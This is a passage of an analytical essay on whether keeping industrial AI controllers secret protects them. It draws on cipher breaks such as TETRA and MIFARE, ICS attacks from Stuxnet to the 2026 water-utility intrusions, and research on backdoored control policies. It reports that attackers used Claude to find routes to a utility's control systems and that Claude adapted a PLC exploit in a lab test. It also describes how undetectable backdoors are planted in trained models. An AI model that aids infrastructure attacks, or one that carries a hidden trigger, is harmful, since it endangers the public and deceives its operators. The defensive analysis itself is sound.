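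*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) overcame several limitations of earlier tools, which tended to fail on other processors, heavily optimised code or quantized networks, whose weights the vendor has rounded to save memory. It uses a large language model to recognise what each piece of machine code does, then runs the program and reads the weights from memory. It requires no knowledge of the original network and works with any input in the right format.

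Li and colleagues tested it on 96 compiled programs made from 12 common network designs. For the 88 that were not quantized, it recovered nearly identical networks. For the eight that were, it recovered networks that behaved similarly, with an average accuracy of 72%. Quantization, which rounds the weights, hides some information, but perhaps not enough. The surrogate in the traffic-signal study was only 79% accurate and was still good enough to plan an attack from, although the two percentages measure different things. None of the 12 designs was a plant controller, but a typical control policy is smaller and has simpler layers, which should make it easier to recover if anything. Tools of this kind reduce the one-off effort of learning a design that many plants share.

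Concealment protects a controller better when its weights never leave a protected chip than when they are stored in an ordinary file. Researchers can try to infer the weights from the processor's power consumption, but this is much more laborious than reading a file. *Guess My Weight* (2026) studies an attack on a single weight in a small network running on a microcontroller. The attacker must know the network's architecture, choose its inputs, measure its power use and have an identical device to practise on. The attack targets a weight in the first layer because the inputs to later layers depend on weights that the attacker does not yet know. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* notes that methods that rely on side channels or on reading memory can succeed on a test bench yet fail often against real applications.

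Even if the vendor keeps the policy in its cloud to avoid handing out copies, the program that checks the policy's commands and passes them to the valves still runs at the plant, usually on a PLC. That program contains the limits and the mapping of inputs to outputs. PLCs from different manufacturers store their programs in different formats, so each analysis tool used to be restricted to a particular platform. *PLC-BinX* (2026) presents a framework that works across several platforms and separates the control logic from the supporting code. Its purpose is defensive, since investigators need to know what a PLC is running after an attack, but an intruder could use the same kind of analysis to find out which commands the local program would let through.

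## What happened to secret ciphers, industrial protocols and source code

In those experiments, researchers decided in advance how much the attacker would know. Manufacturers of real equipment have kept designs secret for decades, and some of those secrets have come out. Few concerned learned controllers, so most of the evidence comes from radio ciphers, travel cards and industrial device protocols.

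### TETRA's secret ciphers

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued the Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA) standard in 1995. Police forces in more than 100 countries use it. So do railways, pipeline operators, and electricity and water utilities, some of which send commands to remote equipment over it. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the authentication algorithms and four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, secret. Manufacturers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them and had to protect their radios against reverse engineering.

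The small Dutch security firm Midnight Blue began work on the algorithms on 1 January 2021. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) explains that the firm's researchers chose an ordinary Motorola radio and found firmware on amateur radio forums. The algorithms were in an encrypted module that only a protected part of the processor could open. The researchers used software flaws to run their own code on the radio, then worked out the module's key from tiny differences in how long decryption took. By 14 December 2021, less than a year after starting, they had uncovered algorithms kept secret for a quarter of a century and contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre.

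The most serious discovery was in TEA1, the cipher for commercial users, including most infrastructure operators. Its keys are 80 bits long, but a hidden step compresses each key to 32 bits before use. An attacker therefore needs to try only about 4 billion keys, which took Meijer and colleagues 52 seconds on a gaming graphics card. Trying all 80-bit keys at the same speed would take about 460 million years. An attacker who knows the algorithm can read live and recorded traffic and encrypt forged messages.

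Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defended the design in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said export controls had required the shorter key and 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded by running the attack on a laptop from 1998. An ETSI spokeswoman said manufacturers knew about the reduced key length and could have told their customers. But confidentiality agreements kept the algorithm itself secret, so a utility that read "80-bit key" could not check it.

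The researchers reported five flaws in all.

| Flaw | Could outsiders have found it in public documents? | Remedy offered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reset a radio's clock so that it reuses old encryption | Yes | Firmware update, frequent new keys |
| An attacker can alter encrypted messages without the key | Yes | Firmware update, frequent new keys |
| TEA1 shortens its key to 32 bits | No | Another layer of encryption on top |
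| A weak disguise for radio identities lets an attacker track users | No | New authentication standard, in the long term |
| A false base station can force a session key of zero | No | Firmware update |

Murgatroyd argued that every flaw except the one in TEA1 lay in the protocol rather than in the secret algorithms. This is only partly right, because Meijer and colleagues needed the algorithms to discover the last two. His argument also gives little support to secrecy. The clock flaw affects all the ciphers, and an outsider could have found it in public documents at any time. Meijer and colleagues suspect that nobody did because the secrecy around TETRA discouraged researchers from studying it.

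The researchers found no serious weakness in TEA2, a secret cipher that European emergency services use. TEA3 contains an odd substitution table, but Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, told Zero Day that he and his team could not see a way to exploit it. TEA2 held up without its secrecy in this first public examination, whereas TEA1 had little other protection.

### Repairs and the decision to publish

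Midnight Blue and the Dutch authorities spent more than a year and a half warning manufacturers and users before the public announcement in July 2023, compared with the usual six months for hardware. ETSI had issued a revised standard in October 2022, along with three new ciphers. But nobody can repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios, so an operator has to update or replace every device on the network to move to another cipher. The researchers recommended TEA2, but ETSI's licence restricts it mainly to European public-safety bodies, so an electricity company could not simply adopt it.

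ETSI at first intended to keep the new ciphers secret too. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that governments had strongly recommended this, and he described obscurity as "also a way of maintaining security". That October, his committee reached full consensus to publish all seven ciphers and both sets of authentication algorithms (ETSI, 2023). ETSI explained that secrecy had been normal in the early 1990s, but that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before equipment is widely deployed. ETSI's 40-page *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms specification; Part 3* (2024) sets out the original authentication algorithms.

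Midnight Blue had advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, a separate layer between the sending and receiving radios. Meijer and colleagues could not vouch for its security, because manufacturers kept those designs confidential too. Midnight Blue then spent about a year extracting and studying one popular version, from the radio maker Sepura. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the results. One variant uses AES, a respected public cipher that has been through decades of scrutiny, but the confidential design around it undoes much of that benefit by reducing the effective key from 128 bits to 56. If testing a key took as long as it did for TEA1, one graphics card would need about 28 years to try every key, and a thousand cards would need ten days.

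The 2025 work also showed that some earlier repairs had failed. ETSI's fix for the clock flaw did not prevent the attack. Some operators had tried to limit their exposure by running TEA1 alongside a stronger cipher, but these networks use one key for both, so an attacker who breaks TEA1 also gets the key to the stronger cipher. Radios also accept unencrypted messages on encrypted networks. Midnight Blue used this weakness to inject false control traffic in a demonstration of an industrial system. *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end*, the firm's talk, describes this attack as previously theoretical. The firm warned that an intruder on a real network might be able to open circuit breakers in substations.

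Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone has exploited the 2023 flaws. That is weak reassurance for TEA1, because passive eavesdropping leaves no trace.

### A false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway

On 5 April 2026, a false emergency alarm sent over the TETRA network of Taiwan's high-speed railway stopped four trains. Prosecutors indicted a university student in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (張, 2026) reports from the indictment that a friend had supplied a standard radio and the network's settings, and that the student guessed the remaining identifier from experience. The trains' combined delay was 48 minutes.

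The Next Web had earlier given a different account, in which the student broke through seven layers of verification with a laptop and radio equipment he had bought online, and the railway had not changed its cryptographic keys for 19 years. If the prosecutors are right, he needed no flaw in any cipher, so it would have made little difference whether the algorithms were hidden or published. If The Next Web is right, the railway gave up the main advantage of a key over a hidden design, which is that a key can be replaced.

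The repair was quicker than for TEA1. 三立新聞網's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善* reports that the regulator demanded improvements to radio monitoring, identifiers and equipment management, and has confirmed that the railway completed them. The railway also added identity checks for radios joining the network.

### The MIFARE Classic card

MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip from the 1990s that opened office doors and stored fares on London's Oyster card. Its maker, now called NXP, kept the cipher secret. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had recovered much of it by photographing the chip's layers under a microscope and reconstructing the circuits.

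A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen recovered the MIFARE Classic cipher in 2008 without opening the chip. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) describes how the group inferred the algorithm from the way cards and readers responded to messages. The key was only 48 bits long, and structural weaknesses in the cipher made it quick to recover. NXP asked a Dutch court to prevent publication, and the court refused. No software update could change a cipher built into a card's circuits, so transport operators had to issue new cards over several years.

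The Nijmegen method resembles how an attacker would build a surrogate of a hidden policy. But the group had an advantage over most outsiders who target a plant, because it could buy cards and send them as many messages as it liked.

### Industrial devices and their protocols

Many industrial devices receive commands through protocols that only their manufacturer has documented. *OT:ICEFALL* (2022), a study by the security firm Forescout, examined such devices and disclosed 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers. Many of these flaws were absent protections rather than programming errors. For instance, some protocols let anyone with network access to a device change its program without proving who they were.

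Forescout also recorded that reverse engineering took between one day and two person-weeks for a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several protocols. If a specialist costs an attacker $200,000 a year, that is at most about $8,000 for one protocol and about $100,000 for a complex system. In the earlier example, even a design that cost $200,000 to learn failed to protect a single site. Beginners would take longer than Forescout's highly skilled team, but one skilled team can supply its findings to many others.

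About three-quarters of the affected product families had some form of security certification. Forescout attributed this partly to narrow evaluations and to tests that checked whether a security function existed, not whether it could withstand an attacker. Customers who could not examine the protocol had little to rely on except the certificate.

Forescout disclosed a few more flaws in other manufacturers' products in late 2022 and in 2023. Since then, tools for reading compiled code, such as NeuroDeX and PLC-BinX, have probably made reverse engineering easier, so the 2022 figures are probably an upper estimate for a skilled team today.

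### Comparing open and closed software

Case studies cannot show whether secret designs usually fare worse than public ones. Comparisons of open-source and closed software provide better evidence, but they mostly cover ordinary programs rather than plant controllers.

Guido Schryen, in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), compared published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used open-source and closed-source packages, including operating systems, browsers, databases and office software. He found that neither kind had a general advantage. The severity of flaws depended more on the type of application, and how well developers patched them depended on the policy of the vendor or project. A buyer would therefore learn more from a vendor's patching record than from knowing whether its code was open.

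Sam Ransbotham found evidence in favour of secrecy. *An Empirical Analysis of Exploitation Attempts Based on Vulnerabilities in Open Source Software* (2010) matched known flaws with about 400 million alerts from intrusion-detection systems, recorded in 2006 and 2007. Attackers were more likely to try to exploit flaws in open-source software than in closed-source software, and their attempts began sooner, spread to more targets and were more numerous. These results fit the idea that attackers can write exploits more easily when they can read the code and its fixes.

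The two results are compatible, because Schryen counted flaws and repairs while Ransbotham counted attempts to use flaws. However, a closed product may have few published flaws either because it has few flaws or because few people have looked for them. Intrusion alerts mostly record attacks that the detection system is already set up to recognise, and they include attempts that failed. Careful attacks on a single plant, which matter most to infrastructure operators, would account for almost none of the 400 million alerts.

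Hall and colleagues cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's point that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix faults promptly. They also cite an argument that those who benefit from open-source software have too little incentive to maintain it. A controller for butadiene columns would attract few volunteers, so its vendor might gain little from publishing the code unless somebody paid for a review.

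Both statistical studies predate tools that use language models to analyse compiled code. Such tools push λ, which represents the handicap of working without the source in Anderson's model, down towards one. This would shrink the advantage Ransbotham measured for closed software, but the tools would also let defenders examine products whose source they do not have.

### Secrets missing from the record

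The public record of broken secrets is a biased sample of secret designs. Suppose manufacturers have 100 secret designs, of which 50 have serious flaws. Researchers study 20 at random, find flaws in 10 and publish papers only about those, so every secret design in the literature is flawed. If only 20 of the 100 had flaws, the researchers would publish about four papers, and every design in the literature would still be flawed. TETRA and MIFARE Classic therefore cannot show what share of secret designs are weak, or how often secrecy fails.

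Some ciphers stay secret partly because researchers choose easier targets. Meijer and colleagues avoided radios that seemed to have the ciphers built into the processor, because reverse-engineering hardware takes considerably more time and money. They also never recovered TEA4, which few networks use and Motorola's firmware did not include. Stronger concealment worked in the limited sense that it led this team to choose other radios.

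The bias also works in the opposite direction, because outsiders often can't tell a secret that attackers have already broken from one that nobody has. After Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms, it learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. They had found the same weakness in TEA1 and did not intend to publish it. Without Midnight Blue, TEA1 might still count as a successful secret. An intelligence service that found such a weakness would have even more reason than these researchers not to disclose it.

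The law can also keep findings out of the record. Dejan Ornig, a Slovenian student, discovered that his country's police radios lacked authentication, despite claims in official documents that they used it. According to *Student Arrested in Taiwan for using SDR and Handheld Radios*, he received a seven-month suspended sentence after seven years of hearings. Others who find such a fault may reasonably decide to say nothing.

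A study avoids much of this bias if it reports every product it examined, including any that passed. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) inspected 45 industrial product families from ten major vendors and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every one. The researchers did not choose the 45 families at random, so the result may not hold for the whole industry, but it is still much stronger evidence than a list of famous failures.

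Once competent teams tried to uncover them, TETRA's ciphers lasted less than a year and the industrial protocols lasted days to months. The ciphers had stayed out of public view for decades before that, so a vendor's 20 years without a leak may only mean that nobody has seriously tried to uncover the secret, or that nobody has reported trying.

### From ciphers to trained policies

Concealment looks somewhat better for a trained policy than for a cipher. Millions of radios contained TETRA's ciphers, while a policy trained for one plant may exist in only a few copies. Knowing the design also helps an attacker less. Anyone who knew TEA1 could read all the traffic it protected, but in the experiments on car and drone controllers, attackers without the weights could often still do a good deal of harm.

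The case for publication is also weaker for learned control systems. Cryptographers know what a good cipher should do and have decades of practice attacking ciphers, so ETSI could expect useful reviews when it published its algorithms. Reviewers have no comparable way to certify that a neural network will behave well for every set of sensor readings. They would probably find some faults in a published network, but even a long review could not justify as much trust in it as AES has earned.

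A learned policy is easier to replace than a radio cipher, because a plant can change its policy without asking its neighbours to do the same, whereas an operator changing the cipher on a TETRA network has to update or replace every radio on it. However, the experiments at the simulated traffic signal suggest that a retrained policy may inherit much of its predecessor's weakness, while a new cipher can remove the old one's completely.

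The TEA1 case applies most directly to vendors that know of a fault in their controller. A vendor might discover that a certain combination of readings makes its policy empty a tank, and keep quiet because outsiders are unlikely to find it. Like a TEA1 customer, the operator would then go without an extra safeguard it could have installed. Intruders might still learn of the fault from a former employee or find it with a surrogate.

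The flaws in TETRA's protocol matter to a learned controller even if its vendor keeps the weights secret. If a water utility sends tank levels over a network that accepts forged messages, an intruder can falsify those readings without knowing anything about the controller's policy.

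## Attacks on working plants and the knowledge they required

An intruder who can forge readings or send commands to a plant still has to know which ones would cause damage. Opening a valve might flood a street, or it might do nothing because another valve downstream is closed. The strongest argument for obscurity in infrastructure starts from this difficulty, since much of the information an attacker needs exists only in the operator's files and in its staff's memory.

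### Process comprehension

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, coined the term "process comprehension" for an understanding of all the physical and computing parts of a system that keep a service, such as the supply of clean water, running safely. They explored what this involves on a small rig with two water tanks and the kind of control equipment real utilities use.

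The attacker in their scenario wants to move water from one tank to the other until the second overflows, without the operators noticing. The attacker must know which pump and valve send water in that direction, which safeguards in the PLC's program would interfere, and whether a mechanical device such as a one-way valve blocks the flow. To hide the overflow, the attacker must also know where each tank's level is reported. The operators' screen shows the second tank's level, but a separate gauge on the first tank sends readings to a remote control centre, where staff could see the level falling.

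No single device on the rig held all this information. A program copied from the PLC may contain only bare memory addresses, while the engineer's copy has comments explaining what each part does. The configuration of the operators' screens links those addresses to named pumps and valves, and piping diagrams show mechanical safeguards that don't appear in any program. Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than disruption that operators would detect immediately. They also expected that attackers would have to study each site afresh, even when two treatment works do the same job.

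*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the same barrier. A company that makes one product in two factories may control them quite differently, because the buildings, regulations and machinery differ. An attacker may then have to study each factory separately, which adds to the cost of each attack in the earlier example. The barrier is lower for knowledge of the devices themselves. Ten companies held 67% of the global market for factory automation in 2019, so an attacker who has learned one maker's equipment can reuse part of that knowledge elsewhere.

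The argument gives an operator better reasons to hide its piping diagrams than to hide a controller's weights. The attacker on the two-tank rig needed to know the PLC's safeguards but did not need to predict every decision the PLC made. In a plant with a learned controller, the closest equivalent to those safeguards would be the fixed limits around the policy.

The diagrams are not especially well hidden either. Green and colleagues point out that engineers keep them on ordinary workstations, laptops and backup servers, which intruders can search with ordinary tools. Part of the barrier is the time it takes to understand an unusual plant, which an attacker would still have to spend even if the utility published every drawing.

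### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Four attacks show how determined intruders dealt with these obstacles. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Russian hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, the second time with the CRASHOVERRIDE malware. In 2017, the Triton malware interfered with the safety system of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

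| Attack | What the attackers had to learn | Whether a closed protocol stopped them | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | How the centrifuges ran, and what changes of speed would break them | No; the malware reached the PLCs through Siemens's own engineering software | Iran replaced broken centrifuges; researchers discovered the malware in 2010 |
| Ukraine, 2015 | How operators switched the grid from their screens, and how customers reported faults | No; the intruders used the operators' own software | Crews restored power by hand within hours |
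| Kyiv, 2016 | Part of the grid's layout; the malware searched for the rest | No; it mostly used published standards | An attempt to disable protective equipment failed, and the blackout was short |
| Triton, 2017 | How the plant's safety controllers worked | No; the malware used the controllers' undocumented protocol | A mistake in the malware shut the plant down before any damage |

These attacks took a long time to prepare. Cary and Cebul found that attackers had stayed inside industrial targets for as long as seven months before striking, and the group behind Triton reportedly needed almost a year to get from its first foothold to the safety system. It is not publicly known how long Stuxnet's makers spent studying Natanz, but they reportedly tested the malware on many of the machines used in enrichment. Few criminals would fund that much preparation, so the need for process comprehension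 probably keeps most of them from attempting such attacks.

Closed protocols were a much weaker obstacle. Triton is the clearest test, because the maker of the safety controllers it targeted had never published their protocol. But the maker's engineering software also used that protocol, so anyone who obtained the software could study how it communicated with the controllers. This fits the finding in *OT:ICEFALL* that skilled analysts need days or weeks to work out such a protocol.

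Secrecy may still have helped limit the damage from Triton. The mistake in the malware put the safety controllers into a fail-safe state, which shut down the plant, and Cary and Cebul report that the attackers could otherwise have caused physical damage. Programmers are more likely to make mistakes with a device that has no public manual. Malware called Havex, which only gathered information about industrial networks, reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown by accident in 2014. But attackers also make mistakes with well-documented equipment, and a group that has seen its malware fail can correct it before the next attempt.

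The Kyiv attackers did not need to fully understand the system they attacked. Some parts of their malware used information from the previous year's attack, while others searched the network for devices that the attackers could not identify in advance. Cary and Cebul expect such malware to disrupt more often than it destroys, because its developers cannot be sure what it will do at a particular site. Disruption would still be enough for an attacker who only wanted to cause a blackout.

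These cases show that a well-funded group can acquire the necessary knowledge, and that operators benefited from measures other than secrecy, such as having crews who could close a breaker by hand. It is not possible to tell from them how often obscurity works, because attackers who studied a plant and gave up would leave little public trace.

### Exposed controllers at American water utilities

In late July 2026, hackers disrupted the controls of water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Utilities in other states reported similar incidents. The incidents that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described that month all involved two older PLC models that their owners had left reachable from the internet.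 The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attackers changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so utilities could not monitor or control their equipment.

The attackers could change a PLC's password without understanding the process or the PLC's role in it, although that role largely determined the harm. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the effects depended on whether the device controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure.

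Most of the Minnesota utilities kept running by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*, and utilities said water quality had not suffered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that attacks on water systems had led to boil-water notices. Both reports can be true because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when the pressure drops, and a utility may warn customers before it knows whether this has happened.

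These attacks also spread across many sites, which Stuxnet could not have done. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted over 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted in July (Kovacs, 2026). By September the campaign had reached utilities in 12 states, some of which briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Officials suspected hackers linked to Iran, though the federal government had not confirmed this as of early August. Differences between towns' pipes gave little protection because the attack did not depend on them.

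Some intruders went further and altered PLC programs, which at least one organisation found at several of its sites. A federal advisory of 22 July, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, had already warned that Iranian hackers were changing PLC programs, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators of the anomalies". Green and colleagues considered hiding an attack one of the hardest parts of a targeted operation. The advisory suggests that attackers now try to hide their attacks at ordinary utilities too. This may take less knowledge than it did at Natanz, because a small water works has fewer screens and gauges to falsify.

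A learned controller that sent its commands through one of the hijacked PLCs would have lost control of the pump when the operators did, no matter how secret its weights were.

### A forecast about AI

Cary and Cebul predicted in 2020 that machine learning would make good attackers better without doing much for less skilled ones. It could help an attacker model a plant and rehearse an attack, but the attacker would still need to get data out of the plant's network, write code for its many proprietary protocols, and understand industrial engineering. They concluded that only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit from such modelling.

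In one of the experiments behind the forecast, researchers trained two kinds of model on data from a water-treatment testbed's historian, the database that stores a plant's past measurements and commands. A search program then tried random combinations of settings on the models and found 27 ways to make a tank overflow. Further tests showed that these attacks also worked on the real testbed. A working plant might have resisted them better, because the tests did not include mechanical protections such as relief valves, which do not appear in the historian's data and which no network attack can switch off.

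For this purpose, the historian was enough, which qualifies Green and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker has to combine many sources. The same kind of records are often used to train a learned controller or, as at Yokkaichi, to build the simulator on which it trains. An intruder who copied such a simulator would have much of the process comprehension for that part of the plant in one file, and could use it to rehearse an attack. Buying a learned controller may therefore make a plant's secrets easier to steal, unless the vendor and the operator guard the training files as carefully as the plant itself.

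### What attackers have done with AI

An intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 gave early evidence of whether the forecast was accurate. It was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* explains that the firm Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos to assess the threat to the utility's control systems. Dragos found that the unidentified attackers had relied heavily on AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude. IANS's *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) reports the finding that the AI identified routes towards the utility's operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment, without any prior industrial context.

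Recognising which machines on an office network lead to a plant used to require someone who knew what industrial systems look like. In this case, the AI identified them. An attacker who has found a route to the control network still has to learn what the pumps do, but the case is evidence that AI can also help attackers who lack industrial expertise.

In August, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA (2026) reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed actors preparing attacks were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs in the United States. The actors looked for devices that were exposed to the internet and poorly protected. The agencies said AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time that attackers needed to write working tools for industrial systems.

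This contradicts part of the 2020 forecast, which treated the need to write code for proprietary protocols as a lasting obstacle. The scripts used an open-source library that can read and change a Siemens PLC's memory. Green and colleagues had used the same library on their rig in 2017, so the protocol was no longer much of a secret years before AI tools could write the rest of the program.

The advisory is weaker evidence about physical harm. It reported no damage, and the agencies judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance for later attacks. They said the actors were reading data from the PLCs to understand the systems around them, so the actors were still trying to gain process comprehension. A Siemens spokesperson played down the danger, telling TechCentral.ie that the company had seen no increase in attacks and no unknown vulnerabilities in its industrial products. Both accounts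 could be true, since reconnaissance might not appear as a rise in attacks.

On 5 December the FBI warned of a broader wave of automated intrusions. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, reported that attackers had been running such campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. AI tools sped up the work from reconnaissance to data theft. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at government bodies and infrastructure organisations.

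The technical signs of attack that the FBI listed concern logins, web applications and cloud accounts. Intrusions into such office systems still matter for plants, because engineers keep piping diagrams and annotated PLC programs on them. If attackers can search hundreds of office networks automatically, an operator can rely less on attackers not bothering to look through its files.

### A laboratory test on a closed device

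Forescout, the firm behind *OT:ICEFALL*, published a test in September 2026 of how far AI could replace an expert on a single industrial device. Its researchers already had a program that exploited a known flaw to take control of one WAGO PLC. They asked Claude to adapt it to a similar WAGO model, for which they had the compiled firmware and a working unit but no source code.

Claude succeeded with a great deal of help. Forescout reported that a researcher had to steer it away from dead ends and explain parts of the firmware. The last stage cost $535.74 in AI usage and took eight and a half hours over several days. Paying a specialist on $200,000 a year to attend throughout would have added about $850. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it wrote two working demonstrations in 12 minutes. It then destroyed the PLC while trying to extend the attack.

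Forescout acknowledged that the same researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the device, so the test does not show that AI had made this kind of attack cheap. But the test probably understates what attackers could do by the time it was published, because the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Forescout pointed to more capable models that were finding vulnerabilities at scale.

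The destroyed PLC also shows why it matters whether an attacker can practise. An attacker can cheaply practise on a second-hand unit, even if it breaks, but can't do the same with a one-off plant because there is no spare copy.

The test started with a known flaw and a nearly identical device, so it is weak evidence of how well AI could analyse an unfamiliar controller. It also did not involve a working process. An intruder who controlled a PLC could switch a pump on, but would still need other information to know which pump to choose. The evidence from 2026 shows AI making it easier to learn about networks and devices. The main evidence about knowledge of a particular plant still comes from testbeds, where one set of records was enough to plan an overflow.

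### Whether anyone has attacked a learned policy

The attackers in these incidents targeted PLCs, operators' computers, safety controllers and office networks. None of these accounts describes an attack on a learned controller's policy through its weights, its training or small falsifications of its inputs. Such an attack could still have happened. If someone fed slightly false readings to a water plant's dosing policy, the plant might perform poorly for a few weeks and the utility might blame a faulty gauge. Even a utility that found the cause might not publish it.

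Learned controllers are still rare, so their absence from these reports is not evidence that concealment protects them. If one water system in a thousand used a learned controller, a random sample of a hundred systems would include none about 90% of the time. Even at a plant with a learned controller, the intruders of July 2026 could have caused flooding by locking the operators out of a PLC, which is far easier than working out how to deceive a neural network.

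Attackers' incentives may change as utilities take exposed PLCs off the internet and more of them install learned controllers. An attacker who can falsify a sensor's readings but can no longer reach the pump's PLC would have more reason to study the learned policy that uses those readings to control the pump.

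## What concealment costs operators and what the law requires them to disclose

A vendor that hides its controller from attackers usually hides it from the customer too. The town with the water tank may own a sealed product whose weights, reward function and training data only the vendor has seen. If training introduced a flaw, whether by accident or deliberately, the town has few ways of finding out.

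### Backdoors planted in training

According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a policy with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called a trigger, and then does what the attacker chose, which is often unsafe. For the tank, the trigger might be an unusual pattern in the last digits of several gauge readings. The policy would fill the tank and pass every acceptance test, then stop the pump when somebody fed it the pattern.

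Some attackers control the training process, and others can only corrupt its data. One early attack added samples containing the trigger and changed the rewards to favor the wrong action. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes later attacks that needed far fewer altered samples because they targeted the moments in training that influence the policy most.

An honest vendor can also deliver a backdoored policy. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) presents two attacks that need less access than the earlier ones. One works through the buffer in the training software that stores the policy's trials. The other edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no training data. *PNAct* (2025) presents backdoors for policies trained to respect safety limits, and assumes a customer who outsources the training or downloads a finished policy. Most utilities would obtain a policy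 in one of those ways.

Most of this research uses simulations, but *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tested its attack on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The attacker could alter only some of the robot's observations, much like an intruder who controls one gauge at a plant. The paper reports that the attack consistently outperformed earlier backdoor attacks.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes defending deployed policies by planning ahead through many possible sequences of actions. A utility would need a simulator of its plant to do this, and the vendor may have the only one.

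### Backdoors that tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no practical test can detect.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the least significant digits of its input contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants; otherwise, it answers as the original model would. A customer who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the two models differ. Someone who records a triggered input cannot use it to make another.

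Suppose an ordinary set of tank readings had a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing such a check. At one reading every five minutes, the backdoor would open by accident about once every 175 trillion years.

Inspecting the weights might reveal the signature check, but inspection fails against the second construction, which covers networks with a single hidden layer and a simpler learning method called random Fourier features. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Even an inspector who has the weights, the data and those random numbers has no efficient way to tell the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

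Publishing a controller's weights would therefore not guarantee that it is free of backdoors. An inspector would do better to supply the random numbers before training and demand proof that the vendor ran the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such proofs require much more computation and suit a customer who is buying only computing power. Most utilities are also buying expertise, so they may have no agreed algorithm to check against.

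A utility could also train the delivered model a little more, but the signature backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to the inputs works if the operator knows roughly how large the trigger is. For the tank, a centimetre of noise in the level reading would do no harm, but 50 centimetres might disrupt control. A vendor that knows the noise in advance can design a trigger that withstands it, so the operator has good reason to keep the noise settings secret from the vendor, and can change them at any time.

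The proofs cover classifiers, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. The signature construction probably carries over to those policies, since it can be added to an existing model however it was trained. It is less clear whether the stronger result extends to the deeper networks that many controllers use.

### Slower repairs and a single supplier

Ordinary faults are probably a more frequent problem than malicious vendors. Suppose the policy stops the pump when the tank is at 3.5 metres and the town is drawing 40 cubic metres an hour. Staff have three hours and 45 minutes before the tank reaches its 2-metre limit to decide whether the policy is waiting for cheaper electricity or has gone wrong. If the pump were run by a PID controller, an engineer could work out the answer from its three constants. With a sealed policy, staff must reach the vendor or switch to manual control and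 give up the savings.

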